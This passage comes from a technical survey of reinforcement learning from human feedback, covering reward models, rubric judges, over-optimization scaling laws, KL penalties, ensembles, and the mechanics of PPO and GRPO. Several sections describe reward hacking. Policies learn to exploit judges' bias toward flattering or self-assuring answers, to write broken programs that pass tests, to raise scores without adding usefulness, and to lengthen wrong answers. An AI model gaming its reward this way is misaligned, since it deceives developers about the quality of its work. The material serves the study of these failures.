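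| Zhan and colleagues | n comparisons | Bounded class containing the true reward, coverage of a target policy | Best policy under the least favorable plausible reward | Coverage × exponential factor × √(log(class size/δ)/n) |
| Li and colleagues | n prompts with true rewards | Linear reward, feature coverage with a remainder of order 1/n | KL-regularized optimum, or gradient ascent for T steps | n^(−1/2), plus T^(−1/4) or T^(−1/8) |

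### What developers use as a reward

The neural reward model is the closest counterpart to the theorists' linear one, but it has no fixed features from which to compute Σ and the pessimistic deduction. Its errors can be large. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and each had at least one category with mediocre results or worse. In a category called hedge stripping, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

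An AI judge is a language model that reads a response and grades it, often against a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI, which used one fixed set of principles for every task. Newer rubrics are specific to the prompt. For the benchmark HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and other projects generate rubrics automatically. The paper also lists weaknesses noted in earlier work, including that fixed rubrics become outdated as the policy changes and that errors are worst among the highest-scoring responses, which training pushes the policy to produce.

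*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The bias may favor long answers, flattering ones, or ones that include assurances of their own correctness. In this account, reward hacking is training that raises the bias. More data or repeated grading averages out the noise but not the bias. A biased judge violates realizability, which every bound in the table assumes in some form.

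Researchers have begun to repair and update rubrics. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with exploitable loopholes from sets of rubrics that fail to cover a new trick, and updates the rubrics during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training starts, and mentions another method that drops a random subset of criteria at each step so that the rubric varies. Training the judge can also go wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that was rewarded when its critiques matched those of human raters. The judge learned to produce too many critiques, and under a revised measure it repeated identical ones.

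A verifiable check avoids many of these problems but can still pass a wrong answer. Suppose the reference policy solves a programming task correctly 10% of the time and writes a broken program that passes the tests 1% of the time. The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so as the penalty weakens, broken programs that pass grow from 1% of responses to about 9%, and correct programs grow to 91%. If the developer removes the penalty, as Z.ai did for GLM-5's reasoning stage, every policy that always passes scores equally well on the objective, including one that writes only broken programs. The policy that training reaches then depends on the algorithm.

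Most current pipelines mix these sources, but no theorem in the table covers a mixture. Training is likely to raise the score mainly through whichever part is easiest to increase.

### Over-optimization, measured

A policy has over-optimized its reward when its score keeps rising while the quality the score was meant to measure falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices, using 90,000 comparisons in the main experiments. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

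In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)  PPO: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N responses. Its curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance, so the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed it for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data improved the true reward, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help, whereas four times as many comparisons did.

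Gao and colleagues prove that if a proxy's error were independent, normally distributed noise around a normally distributed true reward, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected true reward. Such noise would make training less efficient but could not cause the decline in these curves, so the proxies must have had a different kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO-style training, which has no separate reward model.

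Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the learner has M comparisons and a divergence budget K. The average gain over the reference policy is then at most

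σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit arises because the learner knows nothing about responses outside its comparisons, which contain at most 2M responses. When p = 1, the gain is at most 4.9 standard deviations with 100,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit. They advise letting K grow like log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

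Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak true reward followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for a straight line in M. Log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, and the difference between √(log M) and log M was clear only for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. This is an unusually close match between a theorem and an experiment on language models, but the experiment selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work.

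### The KL penalty as a substitute for pessimism

Zhu and colleagues argue that developers already practice a form of pessimism, because the KL penalty keeps the model where the reward model has data. But this only partly resembles the theorem's pessimism. The theorem's deduction depends on how well the comparisons cover each direction, while the KL penalty is the same for a well-tested improvement and an exploit if both are equally rare under the reference policy.

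In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had no benefit over stopping training early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the true reward was the same with and without the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely. Whether it does depends on the tail of the reward error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. If the tail is light, as in a normal distribution, loosening the penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true utility. If the tail is heavy, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base model.

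Suppose, for example, that errors have a heavy tail, with a 1/t² chance of an error larger than t. Under the reference policy, one response in 10¹² then has an error above a million. A new policy that gives such responses a total probability of 0.1% raises the average score by at least 1,000 points, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its responses are as before, so its usefulness has barely changed. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, achieving the same gain in the same way would require a divergence of about 500 million, and the penalty would rule it out.

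Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. Rewards with a fixed range, such as pass or fail, can't have heavy tails. But ordinary over-optimization can still happen when tails are light, as with the broken programs that pass their tests.

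### Ensembles and averaged reward models

As far as their developers disclose, none of the pipelines described earlier includes a lower confidence bound on the reward. The closest technique is an ensemble, in which a developer trains several reward models on the same data and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used five models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus λ times the variance. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) has a baseline that uses a single network with several output heads and incorporates the lowest of their scores into the reward during PPO.

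The choice of rule can change which response scores higher. Suppose five models score an ordinary good answer 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and a strange one 0.5, 1, 1, 4 and 6. The strange answer has the higher mean (2.5 to 2.0) but the lower minimum (0.5 to 1.8). Under the variance rule, it wins narrowly at λ = 0.1 and loses badly at λ = 0.5, two of the values that *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* tried. Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives the size of the deduction, up to constants, but developers using neural networks have to tune it.

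WARM, the weight-averaging method that Google built on for Gemma 3, takes less compute than an ensemble because only one network has to run during training. But the averaged network gives only one score, which doesn't show how much the original networks disagree. WARM may make the reward more robust, but it doesn't subtract anything for uncertainty.

Experiments suggest that these methods help but don't solve the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, according to whose title ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust reward models, InfoRM and RRM, against the amplification of unwanted biases. With PPO, the share of biased responses rose under all three, and much faster under WARM. With best-of-N, it rose as N grew, in nearly the same way for all three. All three reward models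 scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones.

The last finding points to a limit of the whole approach. The theorem's plausible set contains every reward function that fits the data, including those no training run would find. Five networks trained on the same comparisons, often from the same starting model, are a small sample of that set and resemble each other. Where they all give the same wrong answer, the measured uncertainty is low.

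### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that a more accurate reward model can even be a worse teacher than a less accurate one. In its proofs, the amount by which a response's score exceeds the policy's average score drives up the response's probability during policy-gradient training. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly, so it doesn't measure this amount.

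In the wine stain example, suppose one reward model scores the vague, passable and excellent answers 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1, wrongly putting the passable answer first. With the same step size, a small gradient step from the reference policy raises the true average reward about 170 times as much with the second model as with the first. With unlimited training, the first model does better, because it leads to the excellent answer while the second leads to the passable one. A developer with a fixed computing budget might still do better with the less accurate model.

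Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would remove its disadvantage here. Rescaling would not help if the policy almost never produced the responses to which a reward model gives different scores, since nearly every batch of samples would then contain only ties. So the same reward model may train one policy well and another hardly at all, and a benchmark that tests the reward model alone can't show which will happen.

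## Tokens, whole responses and value functions

A reward model scores a finished answer, but a language model writes the answer one token at a time. Most reinforcement learning theory deals with step-by-step problems, in which the learner has to work out which early choices led to a good result. How much of that theory is needed for language models depends on whether the individual steps matter.

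### What value-based theory solves

In a general MDP, the learner doesn't know where its actions lead. A robot that turns left may find a door or a wall, and may find something else the next day. Value-based methods estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterward. The estimates should satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

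Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the Q-value of the best action there. An algorithm can compute Q-values by working backward from the last step, after which there are no more rewards. A learner that can experiment typically adds a bonus to the values of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. A learner with only a fixed dataset subtracts a penalty from those values instead, as in pessimistic reward estimation.

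Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm. Their data are n recordings of a person acting in an MDP with H steps. The only feedback is which actions the person chose, and the person makes no comparisons. They use a model from econometrics in which the person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q includes the future rewards the person expects. The algorithm first fits Q to the choices by maximum likelihood. It then subtracts the estimated value of the next state, which leaves an estimate of the immediate reward. Finally, it runs value iteration with a penalty for state-action pairs that are rare in the recordings.

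Suppose that at the last step, action A has an estimated value of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1, while action B has an estimated value of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5. Subtracting the penalties leaves 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the algorithm picks A and passes 0.6 back as the value of that state. Uncertainty about later steps therefore lowers the estimated value of the earlier steps that lead to them.

Leaving out logarithms, the policy's loss is at most of order

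(1 + γ) · |A| · d^(3/2) · H² · e^H / √n

where |A| is the number of actions, d is the number of features, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far ahead the person looks. The recordings need to cover only the best policy. Li, Yang and Wang note that, apart from the factor |A| · e^H, the result nearly matches what theorists can prove when the learner observes rewards directly.

That factor makes the bound uninformative for language. If each token is an action, |A| is about 50,000, and a 100-token answer has H = 100. Even with d and the constant set to 1 and γ set to 0, the bound drops below the largest possible loss only after about 10¹⁰⁰ recordings. Treating the whole answer as one action reduces H to 1 but raises |A| to about 10⁴⁷⁰.

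The theorem also assumes a linear MDP, in which the expected value of any function of the next state is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action. In text generation, every combination of a text and a next token produces a different new text. A function of the next state can take an unrelated value for each combination, so the features need as many dimensions as there are combinations. The features are then no more compact than a table with one entry per combination, which the linear assumption was meant to avoid.

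### Turning preferences into rewards

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a more general result, which separates the difficulty of human feedback from the difficulty of the decision problem. It places an interface between the human and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. The interface keeps a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed trajectory for comparison. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the plausible functions roughly agree on the difference in reward between the new trajectory and the fixed one. If they agree, the interface returns that difference. If they don't, people compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a reward difference and discards the functions that no longer fit.

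Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm then needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complex the reward function is and on how much error the algorithm tolerates. It doesn't grow with the number of trajectories the algorithm tries.

The proof requires the true reward to be among the candidates. It also requires a known rule, such as the Bradley–Terry model, that links reward differences to choice probabilities and never becomes flat. If people always picked the better of two outcomes, we could infer the order of outcomes from their choices but not the distances between them. We then couldn't tell whether a guaranteed middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best and the worst. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope is always positive but shrinks exponentially as the reward difference grows, and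 the bound includes a factor of one over the slope squared. For reward differences of up to 10, that factor is about 485 million.

When preferences run in a cycle, Wang and colleagues aim for a randomized policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, instead of a best policy. If raters always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, this policy gives each answer a third of the time.

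The reduction suggests that, at least when its assumptions hold, RLHF is hard mostly because of the underlying decision problem, not because it learns from preferences. For a single chatbot answer, that decision problem is unusual.

### Why a single answer can count as one action

When a model writes an answer without outside input, each step only appends a token, so the training algorithm doesn't have to learn the transitions. The reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

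Under these conditions, the token-level problem and the contextual bandit give the same policy gradient. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so giving every token the final reward r adds up to

Σ r · ∇ log π(token | text so far) = r · ∇ log π(y|x)

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE update for one action, the whole answer y. Nothing in this step is an approximation.

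Value functions are also less useful for language models. In chess, different sequences of moves can reach the same position, and a value function combines what the learner has seen on each of them. Two different texts never turn into the same text, so a table of values couldn't combine experience in this way. A neural network can still generalize between similar texts, but a developer can also estimate the value of an unfinished answer without a value function, by having the model finish it several times and averaging the rewards.

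### Is it still reinforcement learning?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue for a stronger conclusion, that GRPO applied to language models reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning. Their argument relies on two features of the usual setup: each state is just the list of past actions, and every token in an answer receives an equal share of the credit. They set aside the KL penalty and assume that no update reaches GRPO's clipping limits. With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the objective is then a weighted sum of log-probabilities, with positive weights on right answers and negative weights on wrong ones. They call the corresponding procedure filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model answers questions, a program checks the answers, training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

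The weights are not identical. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, so if one answer in ten is right, it gets a weight of 3 and each wrong answer gets −1/3. Samineni and colleagues use equal weights in their version. Their experiments show how much this matters, in percent of test problems solved:

| Model and test | GRPO | Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers | Fine-tuning on right answers only |
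|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, school math | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school math | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, number puzzles | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, number puzzles | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, school math | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, number puzzles | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

The first two methods perform almost equally well on school math. On the number puzzles, the larger Qwen model scored 5.5 points higher with GRPO, a large difference for two methods that are supposed to be equivalent.

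The derivation also works in the other direction. If each batch comes from the current model, scoring right answers +1 and wrong answers −1 gives, on average, twice the REINFORCE update for scores of 1 and 0, because doubling the rewards doubles the gradient and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change its average. Leaving aside length scaling and discarded batches, the "supervised" procedure is therefore a policy-gradient method. Samineni and colleagues do establish that GRPO, as usually set up, does not estimate how much each token contributed to the reward.

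Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers does worse than GRPO. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a synthetic counting task, using the same prompts and checker for both methods. On prompts that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8%, while fine-tuning on correct answers reached 66.9%, slightly below the base model's 67.3%. Chaudhry tried nine fine-tuning settings on each set of prompts but did not search over settings for GRPO. The fine-tuned model learned from answers sampled once, before training, whereas GRPO sampled new ones at each of 300 steps. Resampling the fine-tuning answers in three rounds closed about 30% of the gap. Fresh samples seem to explain part of GRPO's advantage, and learning from wrong answers may explain some of the rest. Chaudhry did not test fine-tuning with both fresh samples and wrong answers.

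*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why equal credit might work as well as it does. In a transformer, later tokens depend on the internal representations of earlier ones through attention, so gradients flow backward from later tokens to earlier ones. If token choices were continuous, this backward signal would on average equal the gradient of the value function. The paper proves that this holds approximately for discrete tokens, with a smaller error when the model is nearly certain of each token. The result may help explain why the update works, but it doesn't separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, because the same gradients flow through attention when fine-tuning uses the same answers and weights those answers the same way.

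### Putting credit back on tokens

Treating the whole answer as one action leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may slow learning. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) compares a learner that receives only a total score with one that receives a score for every token. With A possible tokens and answers of length H, the first needs A^H samples in the worst case. The second needs about A^(ξ+1), where ξ is small if an ideal model would give some answer a high probability. With 10 possible tokens, answers of length 20 and ξ = 3, the second learner needs about 10,000 samples instead of 10²⁰. The token scores in this result are log-probabilities under the ideal model, which nobody can observe.

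Zhong and colleagues approximate them by training a model with DPO, then using its log-probabilities, relative to the reference policy, as token rewards for PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges chat answers, their 8-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. However, they changed the total reward as well as its timing, so we can't attribute the whole gain to finer credit assignment.

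*GRPO-λ* (2025) describes a method that spreads credit unevenly over tokens without training a value network. Models trained with it scored over 3 points higher on average across five mathematics benchmarks than models trained with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points higher. If those gains hold up at larger scales, giving every token equal credit, as GRPO does, is convenient but somewhat less efficient.

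### Why developers dropped the value network

PPO trains a value network, or critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Subtracting the prediction from the actual reward makes updates less noisy, and changes in the prediction within a response show which tokens helped. If the predicted chance of success falls from 80% to 20% after one line of algebra, that line probably contains the mistake.

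According to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek introduced GRPO because the critic takes extra memory and computing power and predicts poorly on long answers. A critic can be as large as the model it assists. GRPO instead estimates the expected reward by averaging the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt. With 32 answers and a true success rate of 30%, that average has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. But it is a single number for the whole answer, so it doesn't show which line is faulty.

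Earlier comparisons had suggested that the critic was dispensable. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that most of the problems PPO was designed to solve matter less in RLHF. In its experiments, simpler variants of REINFORCE did better than PPO, DPO and RAFT, which trains on highly scored samples. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed the value network by relying on three properties of the problem: generating an answer is fast, transitions are deterministic, and the reward covers the whole answer. Samineni and colleagues later found that PPO and GRPO scored within half a point of each other on school math, for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

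Since InstructGPT and Llama 2, most developers who name their optimizer have chosen one without a critic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose whether they train one for their flagship models. Some researchers still use a critic. For example, VAPO, a 2025 method from ByteDance, pretrains its value model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods without a critic dominate current work on language models, while value-based methods remain largely unexplored.

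This has brought practice closer to the bandit models that Zhu, Song, Huang and their colleagues analyze. Theorists had treated an answer as a single action to make proofs possible, and developers later did much the same to save memory. The decision problems are now similar, but the optimizers still differ.

### Agents that act over many turns

When a model runs code, searches the web or talks to a customer, a tool or a person adds text between turns that the model couldn't predict. The natural step is then a whole turn rather than a token, so there are perhaps 20 steps instead of 20,000.

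GRPO remains usable because the probabilities of the tool's outputs don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO over complete trajectories as the emerging standard for training agents. But giving every token equal credit now also rewards luck. For example, an agent that chose well and then hit a server failure gets a negative weight on every token it wrote.

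The formula that solves the KL-regularized objective exactly for whole responses can fail when an action's outcome is random. Suppose an agent can apply a safe fix that earns 0.6, or call an unreliable tool that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β is 0.1. Applying the formula to complete trajectories would put 96% of the probability on calling the tool and having it work. No policy can achieve this, because the agent doesn't control whether the tool works. The correct solution uses the tool's average reward of 0.5, which is its Q-value, and chooses the safe fix 73% of the time. The same problem affects the token rewards of Zhong and colleagues, whose derivation drops a term that is zero only when transitions are deterministic.

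Long tasks also make it more useful to summarize the past. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, change the first of the two features that Samineni and colleagues criticize. They trained models with GRPO to solve grid puzzles one move at a time. One version saw the starting position and the list of past moves, another saw only the current board, and a third saw all the boards and moves so far. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

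| Puzzle | Past moves | All boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.3% | 57.4% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.1% | 44.4% | 75.0% |

On Sokoban and Futoshiki, most of the gain came from showing the board, and removing the history added more. Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason in writing, because when allowed to, models often worked out future boards themselves. The gap may therefore be much smaller for ordinary reasoning models.

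In another experiment, they replaced GRPO's group average with the exact advantage of each move, as a perfect critic would supply. The version given only past moves solved 54.8% of the Futoshiki puzzles, up from 0.1%. The version given the board solved 64.8%, less than before, perhaps because these runs skipped the initial fine-tuning. No developer has a perfect critic for real tasks, but the first result suggests that assigning credit to individual steps can matter a great deal when an agent makes many moves.

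Yuan and Xie's theorems show why a compact state helps. The error of a model that sees only past moves depends on how well training covers the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the model is given the current state, training has to cover only the possible states, but the bound on the error gains a term of 2H³ times the error rate of the next-state predictor, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a task of 100 steps, keeping that term below 1 requires fewer than one wrong prediction in two million. Yuan and Xie suggest applying the method to code debugging, where the state would be the current code and its test results. Their proofs assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is more realistic for a compiler than for a live website.

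## PPO and GRPO as written and as run

REINFORCE follows the gradient of the expected reward. The published formulas for PPO and GRPO depart from that gradient, and the code developers run differs from those formulas.

### The two objectives

PPO works in rounds. A frozen copy of the policy, π_old, writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm takes several gradient steps on that batch before discarding it. At each step, it computes a probability ratio for every token:

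ρ = π_θ(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

The ratio is 1 before the first step and drifts as the weights change. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was after this token than it usually is. PPO uses its critic to compute this estimate. The clip function moves any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε to the nearer limit, and ε is usually about 0.2.

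Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. If A is +1, the objective stops rising once ρ passes 1.2, so the gradient for that token becomes zero. If A is −1, the gradient becomes zero once ρ falls below 0.8. But if A is −1 and ρ has risen to 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped value, −1.5, and the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

GRPO samples G responses to each prompt and maximizes

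(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL

with A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward of response i, |y_i| is its length in tokens, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The two algorithms also apply the KL penalty differently. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of an online course that PPO usually subtracts it from each token's reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

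### One update on eight responses

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a math problem, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | One correct | Four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of a correct answer | +2.65 | +1 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.38 | −1 |
| Advantages without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.875 and −0.125 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

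On the first step all ratios are 1, so clipping has no effect. In the group with one correct answer, that answer gets a weight of 2.65, which GRPO divides evenly among its tokens, so each token of a 500-token answer gets about 0.0053. Each token of a 500-token wrong answer gets −0.00076, and each token of a 5,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of that.

By the second step, the ratios have changed. If the first step raised the probability of a token in the correct answer from 0.010 to 0.013, its ratio is 1.3, and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. The same steps apply to the group with four correct answers, with weights of +1 and −1.

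Without the divisions by length and standard deviation, the first step would on average equal 7/8 of the true policy gradient. It would be an eighth too small because the mean that GRPO subtracts from each answer's reward includes that reward, and a slightly higher learning rate would correct this. The divisions scale different prompts and answers by different factors, which no learning rate can correct.

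Some differences between formula and code are harmless. Lambert's formula for the standard deviation divides by G, but the library function in his code divides by G − 1 by default. With eight answers per group, this shrinks every advantage by 6.5%.

### Weighting prompts by difficulty

For a prompt that the policy solves with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt solved half the time and about 10 for one solved 1% or 99% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the objective with this gradient as the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, whereas the expected reward is the average of p.

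The two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy solves two problems 50% and 56% of the time, and another solves them 3% and 100% of the time. The first has the higher expected reward (0.53 to 0.515), but the second scores higher on GRPO's objective (1.74 to 1.63). A policy that always solves both problems maximizes both objectives, so the difference matters when progress on one problem reduces progress on another, or when training stops early.

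The formula for large groups overstates the effect in small ones. With eight answers per group, 92% of the groups for a prompt the model answers correctly 1% of the time contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. The average weight over all groups, including those, is about 2.6 for the 1% prompt and 1.9 for the 50% prompt, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 5.

Dividing by the standard deviation also helps when a reward model's scores barely differ. Training on such scores is slow under plain REINFORCE, but GRPO rescales them automatically. However, it also rescales differences that the developer meant to be small. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) considers a group in which every answer is correct and a length penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer then has an advantage of √3, whatever the value of α. In such groups, setting α to 0.001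 to express a faint preference for brevity therefore has as strong an effect as setting it to 0.5. In an experiment with normalization turned on, response length fell rapidly, and so did accuracy.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. Because they removed both at once, their experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found, in a small ablation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that removing this division raised a measure of how faithfully the model expresses uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

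Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of advantage normalization in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare this and other design choices, mostly on math problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or by neither gave similar performance, though dividing by the batch's was marginally better.

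Developers have nonetheless moved away from dividing by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes the division in GRPO's advantage, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) omits it and still calls the algorithm GRPO. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which describes training agents to operate computers, turned the division off in runs on up to 512 GPUs because it amplifies noise when nearly all the answers in a group succeed or nearly all fail. A theorem about "GRPO" may therefore concern a different update from the one a lab reports under that name.

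### Response length and empty groups

GRPO's division by length affects right and wrong answers differently. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token, which favors brevity. Among wrong answers, long ones are penalized less per token, so the policy can reduce the penalty by making its wrong answers longer. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias causes part of the growth in response length during reasoning training, which many people took as a sign of emerging reflection.

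PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in the code of all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Experiments that used these implementations to test claims about PPO were therefore testing a modified version of the algorithm.

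Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose similarly under both. After reward growth slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a different remedy, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. All tokens then count equally, so a long answer has more influence than a short one. Lambert warns that this can encourage verbosity. DeepSeek-V3.2's published objective still divides by each response's length.

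DAPO drops groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, since they produce no gradient, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If a new prompt replaces each dropped one, this filtering reduces the update's noise without changing its average direction. If a system instead resampled the same prompt until it got a mixed group, then with groups of eight, a prompt the model answers correctly 1% of the time would get about 13 times as much weight.

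*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups have a bias that depends on the prompt's difficulty, with or without the division by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 1%, a correct answer's true normalized advantage is about 9.9, but in a group of eight it can't exceed 2.65. This bias applies to single groups, and without the two divisions, the update averaged over all groups, including the empty ones, is still 7/8 of the policy gradient.

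The DAPO team added its changes to GRPO one after another and measured the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + replacing empty groups | 50 |

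The largest gain came from replacing groups that contributed no gradient. The table doesn't show what each change would do alone, since each row builds on the one before. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so one percentage point is less than a third of a problem.

Such gains don't always seem to transfer. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues adopted several of DAPO's changes but found no consistent improvement from ignoring cut-off answers, a change that had added 6 points in DAPO's table. They modified GRPO in seven ways, and write that the experiments were too long and expensive to test every combination of data and algorithm.

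### Reused samples and clipping

Generating answers takes longer than training on them, so developers often take several gradient steps per batch (16 in DAPO's system). After the first step, the samples no longer come from the current policy, which the probability ratio is meant to correct for. Clipping then removes a token's contribution to the gradient, including this correction, if its ratio has moved too far in the direction its advantage favors.

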